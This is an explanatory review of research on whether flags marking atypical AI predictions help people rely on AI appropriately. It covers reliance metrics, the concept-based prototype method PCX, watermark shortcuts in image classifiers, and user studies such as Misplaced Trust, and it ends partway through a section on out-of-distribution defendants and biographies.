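# Do explanations that flag atypical predictions improve how people rely on AI?

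## What it means to flag an atypical prediction, and how reliance is measured

An atypicality flag is any message, score or display that shows the user of an AI system that one of its predictions is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a simple flag in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked 800 online workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds up a fixed amount for each feature. One made-up apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment too high. About half of the participants saw red text beside the apartment noting its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

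The apartment task is a case of AI-assisted decision-making, in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. The pair is meant to do better than either alone, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that in many studies it has done worse than the AI alone. Flagging unusual predictions is one proposed remedy, since models tend to be unreliable on cases unlike those they learned from. The question is whether such flags help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

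### What can be unusual about a prediction

*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) presents mock-ups of a system that helps doctors find pneumonia in chest x-rays. The predictions came from DenseNet121, a neural network that classifies images. Some of the alerts flagged out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. For these, the mock-ups used x-rays that looked like those of children, which can mislead a network trained on x-rays of adults.

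Other alerts concerned the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top answer. On a scale from 50% (completely unsure) to 100%, the researchers flagged values of 53–55% and 97–99%. The high values got a green box because unusually high confidence is a reason to rely on the AI more. Every other anomaly got a red box.

The explanation can also be atypical. With each pneumonia prediction, the system showed a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. An alert flagged maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

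*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting when an image classifier makes a prediction for unusual reasons. The method breaks a prediction down into concepts, which are features that people can name, and compares the weight of each with its weight in a prototype, a typical pattern of concept use for that class. A saliency map, by contrast, shows only where in the image the evidence was, not what it was. For one flamingo photograph, the classifier relied more than usual on "water" and less than usual on "red color", though it still predicted "flamingo".

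A prediction can be atypical in one of these ways but not another. The regression in the apartment experiment applied the same $350,000 per bathroom to every apartment, so its reasoning about the three-bathroom apartment was ordinary and only the input was unusual. An x-ray of an adult can look normal and still produce an unusual explanation, such as a heatmap over the neck. The kinds of atypicality can also overlap. Dreyer and colleagues note that out-of-distribution inputs often lead to uncertain predictions, in which case a flag on the input may repeat what a low confidence score already shows.

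### Atypical does not mean wrong

Radensky and colleagues deliberately paired almost every kind of anomaly with both right and wrong predictions. One physician dismissed a heatmap over the head and neck as senseless but still thought the patient might have pneumonia. Two of the ten x-rays that the researchers chose as free of anomalies came with incorrect predictions.

A typical prediction can rest on a bad reason. Dreyer and colleagues found lynxes behind fences and dogs with tennis balls among the prototypes of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If a classifier typically treats the fence as evidence of a lynx, a check for unusual concepts will not flag predictions that rely on the fence.

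How useful a flag can be therefore depends on which predictions are wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can identify, from random errors, which follow no pattern. Atypicality may be one such pattern. If a model's errors are no more common among its atypical predictions than among its other predictions, a flag gives the user no reason to treat the atypical ones differently.

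### Trust and reliance

Schemmer and colleagues adopt a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help people achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, so an experimenter can observe it. They give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and turn down a particular recommendation.

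Trust and reliance often move together. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose synthetic patients with a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust in it after every case. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

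Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour when studying the effect of a particular display. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in a two-feature regression with visible workings than in an eight-feature one with hidden workings, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But both groups' own price estimates were equally close to their model's. The difference in stated confidence did not appear when the experiment was repeated with lower prices.

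Two other self-reports are easy to confuse with reliance. The first is participants' stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks, which *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, calls intended reliance. The second is people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose to 49.8% once participants saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

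### Measures of reliance

To measure how advice affects a decision, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Most recent studies therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this sequence in 20.

The common measures of reliance all use the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer. Suppose someone sorts 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and the AI is right about 80 of them. The person initially disagrees with the AI on 40 reviews, of which the AI is right about 28 and wrong about 12. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer on 14 of the 28 and 3 of the 12, and changes no other answers.

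| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 77 ÷ 100 = 77% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 17 ÷ 40 = 42.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | final answers that match a wrong AI answer ÷ all wrong AI answers | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance rate | final answers that depart from a right AI answer ÷ all right AI answers | 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5% |
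| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to the right answer ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 14 ÷ 28 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |

The agreement fraction is high mainly because the person and the AI agreed on 60 reviews from the start. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure because a switch is a deliberate act. Guo and colleagues likewise define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction takes into account whether the advice was correct.

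Researchers use different denominators to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates. The table's over-reliance rate of 55% includes the 8 reviews on which the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. Srinivasan and Thomason count only disagreements in which the AI is wrong, which gives 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis print a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. All three rates describe the same person's behaviour, so comparing rates between studies means little unless the studies use the same denominator.

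Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR to deal with cases where a person and an AI make the same mistake. The experimenter needs the person's answer from before they saw the AI's to tell whether the AI led them to abandon a correct answer or confirmed an error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two measures and excludes cases of initial agreement for the same reason. A perfect score on each is 100%. In a task with two possible answers, RSR is 100% minus the over-reliance rate as Srinivasan and Thomason compute it. With more possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, and RSR excludes those cases.

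Using RAIR and RSR together can help researchers detect changes that they would miss with a single number. Schemmer and colleagues analysed 199 participants who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, with advice from a support vector machine. When the words that had most influenced the advice were highlighted, RAIR was 38.9%, against 29.6% without highlights. RSR was 69.5% with highlights and 71.9% without, a difference well within chance. Participants with highlights took more good advice without taking noticeably more bad advice, while average trust ratings were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). The result is modest because the rise in RAIR was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05) and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

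Where the answer is a number, such as a price, people can go part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a model's price of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Adopting the model's price gives 1, and keeping the first guess gives 0. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the model's price, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues excluded such cases. In their experiments without a first estimate, they used deviation, the distance between the final estimate and the model's. A small deviation can mean that the person followed the model or that they had the same price in mind all along. Neither measure can show whether reliance was appropriate unless the model's error is known. For the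 three-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced, for example, a large downward deviation is desirable.

Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have tried most of these measures on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer. Text from generative AI often has no single correct answer to score against, and a user can accept only part of the text.

### Less reliance, or better-placed reliance

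A flag may make people warier of the AI in general, or only where the AI errs. Either effect lowers the switch fraction, but only the second is appropriate reliance.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy can depend on which predictions people follow, even when the overall rate of reliance is the same. In its example, an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. If they overrule only the AI's errors and correct each one, their accuracy is 100%. If they overrule only correct advice, it is 33.3%.

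*Beyond Recommender* (2024), which compared different roles for an AI adviser, provides an example of an across-the-board shift. An AI playing devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, whether its performance was high or low.

Guo and colleagues turn the distinction into two quantities, using four terms. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each case, how likely the person and the AI are to be right, and picks the answer more likely to be right. R* is the score of someone who follows the AI as often as the participant did, but on the best-chosen cases. B is the participant's actual score. Δ is the gap between R and the score from always using either the human or the AI, whichever is better overall.

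reliance loss = (R − R*) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (R* − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied these measures to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the main estimate of R fits the observed data too closely and so sets the ideal too high. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

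This finding supports the idea behind atypicality flags, which try to show people which predictions to doubt. It also means that accuracy alone cannot show whether a flag worked. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, show that people can become more accurate by following an AI more often, even if they get no better at telling when it is wrong. Two displays can raise accuracy equally even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less.

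### When a flag pays

To see what a flag has to achieve, suppose an AI makes 1,000 predictions, each a choice among several diagnoses, and the system flags 200 as atypical. The AI is right on 50% of the flagged predictions and 87.5% of the other 800, so it gets 100 plus 700 right, or 80% overall.

A user might ignore the AI's predictions on the flagged cases and decide those cases alone. If the user is right on 65% of them, 130 are correct instead of 100, and overall accuracy rises to 83%. If the user is right on only 40%, 80 are correct, and overall accuracy falls to 78%.

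Flags may also make users distrust the AI in general. Suppose the more skilled user also overrules the AI on 80 unflagged cases, again with 65% accuracy. If these cases are no harder than the other unflagged ones, the AI would have got 70 right, while the user gets 52. Overall accuracy falls to 81.2%.

| What the user does | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI everywhere | 100% | 0% | 800 |
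| Decides alone on flagged cases, right on 65% | 50% | 12.5% | 830 |
| Decides alone on flagged cases, right on 40% | 50% | 12.5% | 780 |
| Right on 65%, and also overrules 80 unflagged cases | 45% | 21.25% | 812 |

Here over-reliance is the share of the AI's 200 wrong answers that the user keeps, and under-reliance is the share of its 800 right answers that the user rejects. The skilled and less skilled users have the same reliance rates, but the skilled user ends up with 50 more correct answers. If the skilled user becomes more suspicious, their over-reliance falls further, from 50% to 45%, but so does their accuracy. This would look like an improvement in an experiment that reported only over-reliance. Half of the AI's errors are also among the unflagged predictions, where the flag doesn't help.

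For a user who would otherwise follow the AI everywhere, the arithmetic has a general form:

gain = flagged cases × (user's accuracy − AI's accuracy) − unflagged cases overruled × (AI's accuracy − user's accuracy)

The accuracies in each bracket are for the cases that bracket describes. The suspicious user gains 200 × 0.15 − 80 × 0.225, or 12 correct answers. The gain would fall to zero if the user overruled the AI on about 133 of the 800 unflagged cases, or one sixth of them.

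A flag therefore helps only when the person is more accurate than the AI on the flagged cases. In the example, the AI is no better than 50% accurate on those cases, yet the less skilled user still does worse by taking over. Users who overrule the AI on only some flagged cases need to be more accurate than the AI just on the ones they overrule. Whether they can be depends on the task. Anyone who has rented a home may notice that three bathrooms for one bedroom is odd, but an x-ray unlike the network's training data may be just as unfamiliar to the doctor.

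## Comparing a prediction with the concepts a model usually uses

A user who gets only a warning still has to work out what might be wrong with the prediction. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), the method that Dreyer and colleagues applied to the flamingo photograph, give the user a score for how unusual a prediction is and a list of the unusual concepts behind it. PCX works on an already trained network and doesn't change its predictions. The researchers tested it on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, three image classifiers whose designs date from 2014 to 2019. They released the method in November 2023 and published it at a computer-vision conference workshop in June 2024.

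### Scoring the concepts behind a prediction

The three classifiers are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has channels, often several hundred, and each responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in the image. PCX treats every channel in a chosen layer as one concept. Nobody defines these concepts in advance, so to find out what a channel stands for, a person looks at the training images in which it mattered most and picks a name such as "feather" or "water".

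PCX then calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's score for the predicted class and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i ← j) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j's input, and z_j is neuron j's total input. If neuron j has a relevance of 10 and gets 3 of its 4 units of input from neuron i, then neuron i receives a relevance of 7.5 from neuron j. A concept's score is the relevance of its channel, summed over all positions in the image. PCX scales the scores so that their absolute values add up to 100%. A concept that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score.

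Relevance differs from activation, which is how strongly a channel responds to the image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example from a VGG-16 network. Its channels for round buttons and dials respond to pictures of both remote controls and laptops, but they count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop computer". Activations alone do not reveal this difference.

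### Turning scores into prototypes

To establish what is usual for a class, PCX calculates the concept scores of all its training images. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per concept, and images that the network recognises in similar ways lie close together. Flamingos standing in water form one cluster, for instance, and close-ups of flamingo heads another. PCX describes the clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

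p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

The symbol ν stands for the list of concept scores. Each distribution N is a prototype with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. The weights λ add up to 1. Since the mean is a list of numbers, PCX illustrates each prototype with the training image closest to its mean.

The person who sets up the method chooses the number of prototypes. With a single prototype, VGG-16's "fireboat" class appears as boats spraying a little water. With four, boats with fountains of different strengths are separated from boats with none. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding prototypes improved outlier detection but made the prototypes less stable when recomputed on different parts of the data.

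### Scoring a new prediction

For a new prediction, PCX calculates the concept scores and then their log-likelihood under the mixture for the predicted class:

L(ν) = log p(ν)

A low value means that the classifier rarely uses this combination of concepts for this class. PCX also finds the prototype that fits the prediction best and subtracts its mean:

Δ = ν − μ

A concept with a large positive difference is overused, and one with a large negative difference is underused.

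The flamingo prediction had a likelihood only slightly lower than usual, and its closest prototype was flamingos standing in water. Even so, the differences in "water" and "red color" indicated an unusual amount of water in the background and a bird paler than most. A user can check both in the photograph.

In an invented example with three concepts and one prototype, each concept has a standard deviation of 0.1 and varies independently of the others.

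| Concept | Prototype mean | New prediction | Difference (Δ) | In standard deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red colour | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −3 | 9 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +3 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 18. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the normal variation in the data:

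d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)

With a single prototype, a prediction's log-likelihood is half of d² below its peak at the mean. Here the difference is 9, so the probability density is about 8,100 times lower than for a prediction that matches the prototype exactly. If the scores followed this distribution, about one prediction in 2,300 would be at least this far from the mean.

Correlations between concepts can change d² a great deal. Because the scores are shares of a total, when one rises, others tend to fall. Suppose that training images with more "water" usually have less "red colour", with a correlation of −0.8. The new prediction fits that pattern, so d² drops from 18 to 10. If the two concepts usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of +0.8, the prediction would break the pattern and d² would be 90. The list of overused and underused concepts would be the same in all three cases.

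The number of prototypes can also affect whether a system flags a prediction. Suppose the class has a second prototype for birds in water, with means of 0.4 for feather, 0.2 for red colour and 0.4 for water, and the same standard deviations. The squared distance from the new prediction to this prototype is 2. Even if the second prototype has a weight of just 10%, the log-likelihood is about 3.3 below the earlier peak instead of 9. A system could therefore flag the prediction with one prototype but not with two.

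A flag also needs a cut-off. Dreyer and colleagues compare a prediction's log-likelihood with those of training images from the same class, but they set no general cut-off for a warning. Probabilities calculated from a Gaussian distribution, such as one in 2,300, are a poor guide to where it should be. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the activations of many image classifiers severely violate the Gaussian assumption. It did not study relevances, but it would be safer to set the cut-off by counting how many known images fall below it. Covariances are also hard to estimate from few images, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge. Their bird dataset, CUB-200, has about 30 training images per species, while the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels.

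### How well the score detects unusual images

Dreyer and colleagues first tested whether relevances work better than activations. They took seven families of animals from ImageNet, such as terriers, snakes and primates. In each family, they built prototypes from eight classes and checked whether the likelihood score could separate predictions for these classes from predictions for five others, which served as outliers. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

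With relevances, the AUC was 70.9% for VGG-16, 78.8% for ResNet-18 and 82.8% for EfficientNet-B0. With average activations, it was 55.8%, 60.8% and 60.2%, respectively. These figures are averages over many layers of each network, and the later layers generally had higher AUCs.

The researchers then tested how well PCX detects out-of-distribution inputs. They gave classifiers trained on birds pictures of scenes, places and textures, and ImageNet pictures without birds. They repeated the test with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, where they used the first 50 classes. PCX had only one prototype per class in these tests, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of using several.

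The comparison included plain confidence and two other methods. The Energy method combines the raw scores for all classes, which the network later converts into probabilities. The Mahalanobis method, from 2018, measures how far a new image's activations are from those typical of each class.

| Average AUC | Birds (CUB-200) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 98.0% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| Plain confidence | 92.0% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
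| Energy | 87.4% | 89.5% | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% | 64.7% | 84.3% |

PCX beat plain confidence on all three datasets, while Energy did slightly better than PCX on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Energy's low average on birds comes mostly from EfficientNet-B0, with which it averaged 70.8%, compared with 95.4% for VGG-16 and 96.0% for ResNet-18. PCX scored at least 97% with all three networks.

The gap between PCX and the Mahalanobis method may be smaller today, because Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with the original version of the method. Müller and Hein found that this version's performance varies greatly between networks because the overall size of the activations varies. Rescaling each image's activations to the same length improved the results consistently across 44 models.

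High scores on this test do not mean that a flag would help a user much, because someone who gives a bird classifier a photograph of a bedroom can already see that it shows no bird. Flags would be more useful for images that resemble the training data, but those are harder to detect. PCX reached 71–83% in the test with related animals.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why images that resemble a known class are hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis method could separate dogs from these classes. It did so with an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced overlapping activations. Li and colleagues conclude that such methods detect unusual features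 rather than unusual inputs. Their experiments did not include PCX, but it faces the same limit because it calculates relevances from the same channels. If the network labels a dog "cat" based on the features it usually uses for cats, PCX can treat that prediction as typical.

When a user is deciding whether to trust a prediction, unusual reasons for it may matter more than an unusual input. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of training photographs of cats sitting in cartons, for which VGG-16 used the features of the cats as evidence for "carton". These predictions had a low likelihood under a single-prototype model, but the network was highly confident in them, so a warning based on confidence would not have flagged them.

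However, the paper's appendix also shows four correct predictions that PCX marked as outliers:

- an ostrich behind a fence, where the fence counted as evidence for "ostrich"
- a sleeping tiger cat on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, whose closed eyes left the concept for cat eyes and heads underused
- a bald eagle hanging in a room as an exhibit, without the usual surroundings
- an ambulance in a very low-resolution picture, where a "blur" concept was overused

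In each case the comparison with the prototype helps explain the flag. Someone who sees that the fence caused the flag can look at the bird and accept the prediction. The explanation for the tiger cat is less helpful, because its closest prototype shows a tiger. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many tigers by mistake.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended PCX to networks that mark flooded areas and find cars in drone images. When the car detector mistook a roof window for a white car, PCX marked the prediction as an outlier because the detector had used the concept "white vehicle side windows" more than usual. This is a single chosen example, and the detector made many mistakes. Its F1 score for cars, which combines missed cars and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57.

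Neither paper reports how often flagged predictions were wrong compared with unflagged ones. Without these two error rates, readers cannot tell whether a user would gain by taking over the flagged cases. An AUC for detecting unrelated images cannot replace them, because a system in use may rarely receive such images.

### When a bad reason is the usual one

As with the lynxes behind fences, a model's usual reason for predicting a class can be a bad one. The clearest example is the "carton" class in ImageNet, where many training photographs carry a pale watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) recounts earlier work showing that a widely used VGG-16 network treats the watermark as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues built a prototype for the class, its most relevant feature was a watermark concept.

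If this network misclassifies a watermarked washing machine as a carton, PCX may therefore not flag the error. It could, however, flag a correct prediction for a photograph of a real carton because the watermark is missing, even though that prediction has a better basis.

Other classes have the same problem. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random watermarks to 998 images and examined how 20 networks trained on ImageNet responded. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also reacted to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, one of the networks, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to these characters.

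A network can use a watermark without depending on it. Achtibat and colleagues studied a watermarked picture of a safe and switched off the 20 channels that contributed most in the area of the watermark. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. A suspicious prototype is therefore a reason to investigate a class, though some predictions of that class will still be sound.

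Newer image models can also learn such shortcuts. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust the internal representations of image models, includes photographs with the name of a wrong class written across them. The text sharply lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, two models that learned from images paired with text. It did not mislead DINOv2, which learned from images alone, in the same way. The researchers had deliberately made the classifiers more sensitive to text by adding the correct class names to the training images.

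In a different failure, blur led PCX to rate a wrong prediction as ordinary. Dreyer and colleagues gave VGG-16 a blurred picture of a scene from outside its training data, and the network classified it as a "Windsor tie". Many training photographs of ties have a low resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties, and one of the prototypes for the class relied heavily on a "blur" concept. The same concept helped make the correct ambulance prediction an outlier, because blur is unusual for ambulances. A user who followed the flags in these two examples would have accepted the wrong prediction and questioned the correct one.

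The list of concepts could still have exposed the mistake. It showed that the picture and the "Windsor tie" prototype had blur in common, which is not evidence of a tie. But to notice this, a user would have to look at the explanation of a prediction that had not been flagged.

Adding prototypes does not solve this problem and can make it worse. When Dreyer and colleagues used more prototypes for "carton", one of them represented cats in cartons. Using a cat as evidence for a carton then counted as one of the network's normal strategies, so a new prediction of this kind would no longer stand out.

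A better remedy is for someone to inspect the prototypes beforehand and attach a warning to the bad ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest this for a "buckeye" prototype that shows whole trees instead of the fruit. Heydari and colleagues propose warning users whenever a new detection falls into the group of blurry cars, which formed one of their detector's four prototypes and made up 11% of the training examples. Because the warning depends on which prototype a prediction matches, it can also cover predictions with a high likelihood. It would catch the blurred "tie" if the inspector had noticed the blur.

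### Human judgement and the lack of user tests

Dreyer and colleagues present PCX as a way to reduce dependence on human assessment, which is slow and can be biased. Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed the method, says on its web page *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* that PCX takes "significantly less human effort" than studying explanations one at a time. With eight prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a person would inspect 8,000 prototypes instead of more than a million training images. Once someone has checked them, a computer can score every new prediction.

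People still make some of the judgements, but at an earlier stage. They choose the layer, the number of prototypes and the cut-off, and decide which prototypes are acceptable. They also name the concepts, which can be difficult when one channel responds to several things. In the "carton" example with eight prototypes, a channel that Dreyer and colleagues associate with spider webs probably responded to the writing on boxes or to the watermark. A user who saw "spider web" listed as a reason for "carton" could easily misread it.

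The user then has to decide whether an unusual concept makes the prediction wrong. The paper's detailed examples help by showing only five concepts each, the three most relevant and the two that differ most from the prototype. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found in human studies that explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. But a prediction can get a low likelihood from many small deviations, none of them large enough to appear on such a short list.

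No published study appears to have tested PCX with users as of late 2026. The original paper, its appendix and the 2026 extension to drone images contain only technical tests and chosen examples. Nobody has measured how long people take with PCX or how well they decide, so the claim that it saves effort rests on how the method works. It is also unknown whether seeing a classifier's likelihood score or overused concepts helps people judge when to follow it.

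The closest evidence is an experiment on concept relevance propagation, the earlier method that PCX uses to locate concepts in an image. In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, and assigned 25 to each of five kinds of explanation. They used two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image in its predictions. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the network.

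Participants who saw concept explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was present and ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it was absent. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four saliency-map methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Concept explanations can therefore help lay people recognise a bad reason, at least when they know which one to look for. The participants were not shown a prototype for comparison or a score for how unusual a prediction was. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because participants did not decide whether to accept the network's answers.

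The participants' impressions did not match their performance. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident, at about 77%, although their accuracy was close to chance. Participants rated concept explanations the least clear. Lapuschkin (2024), one of the developers of both methods, summed up the findings in a talk, calling concept-based explanations "more informative, but also more work and effort".

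PCX is meant to reduce that work, but its displays add a prototype and a set of differences to the concept explanation. Such additions can do harm, since participants in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tended to be more confident in the model's wrong answers when they saw more explanation.

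## How people treat unusual cases when nothing warns them

If people already doubt an AI's predictions on unusual cases, a flag adds little. Experiments without flags therefore provide the baseline for judging whether flags help.

### Wrong advice that looks wrong

In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults decided which of two similar animals a photograph showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar, and which of two photographs contained more people. The AI recommendations came from two convolutional networks, the image classifier ResNet50 for the animals and the crowd-counting network MCNN for the crowds. On test images, the networks were right 72–93% of the time, depending on the animals or the set of crowd photographs.

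Each participant answered 32 questions, eight under each of four treatments:

- no recommendation
- a recommendation alone
- a recommendation with optional videos about the system
- a recommendation with videos that participants had to watch

The researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the wrong ones looked normal and half looked abnormal. An abnormal crowd question had a photograph that was dark, blurry or marred by artefacts. In an abnormal animal question, the network gave very low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals.

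| Recommendation | Followed, animals | Followed, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong, looks normal | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Wrong, looks abnormal | 71.6% | 59.4% |

Participants followed abnormal-looking wrong advice 10–13 percentage points less often than normal-looking wrong advice, but they still followed most of it. Many would have done better alone. On the questions where the advice was wrong, participants who saw no recommendation answered correctly 58.0% of the time for animals and 71.4% for crowds. With the wrong advice, these figures fell to 21.9% and 35.4%, relative drops of about 62% and 50%.

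Participants had some reason to follow the networks. Working alone, they answered 58.7% of all the animal questions correctly, while ResNet50 was right on at least 72% of test images. Participants got no feedback showing how many of the selected recommendations were wrong.

It is also unclear why participants were more sceptical of the abnormal-looking advice. The network's probabilities appeared only in a video, so participants who saw a recommendation alone could not have reacted to them. They may have noticed something odd in the photographs or found those questions easier. Every abnormal-looking recommendation was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected correct advice as often when it looked abnormal.

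### Information about the system

The videos ran for 15–45 seconds each and covered the training data, the network's architecture, its accuracy on that type of question, and its output for the current question. None of them made participants more accurate. Compared with a recommendation alone, compulsory videos raised the rate at which participants followed the advice by 3.7 percentage points for animals and 8 points for crowds, but only the increase for crowds was statistically significant.

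When wrong advice looked normal, participants who had watched any of the four videos followed it significantly more often than those who had not. When it looked abnormal, the differences were in the same direction but not significant. Some participants chose whether to watch, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than those between treatments. Participants who watched the accuracy video were no more likely to follow the network on the types of question where it was more accurate.

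The video about the network's output came closest to an atypicality flag, because it showed how low the two probabilities were for the abnormal animal questions. Its effect seemed to depend on how participants scored on Suresh and colleagues' test of mathematics and logic. On these questions, high scorers followed the wrong advice less often after watching the video, while low scorers followed it more often. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since only two of the ten comparisons across five skill groups and two tasks were significant, one in each direction.

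People may therefore need to know what a normal probability looks like before they can recognize a low one as a warning. More information about the model does not always help, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people shown a model's workings were worse at correcting its mistakes. In a later study of heartbeat recordings, Suresh and other colleagues tried showing people similar past cases instead.

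### Unusual defendants and unusual biographies

The researchers in the 2020 experiment picked the abnormal questions by hand. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) instead created out-of-distribution cases by leaving part of the data out of training. Their models were linear support vector machines, which add up a weight for each feature of a case.

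Two of the three datasets described defendants in the United States. The task was to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release in the pretrial dataset, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in the COMPAS dataset. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 in the pretrial dataset and at least 26 in COMPAS, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The third dataset contained online biographies, and the task was to identify which of five professions each person had. The model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution.

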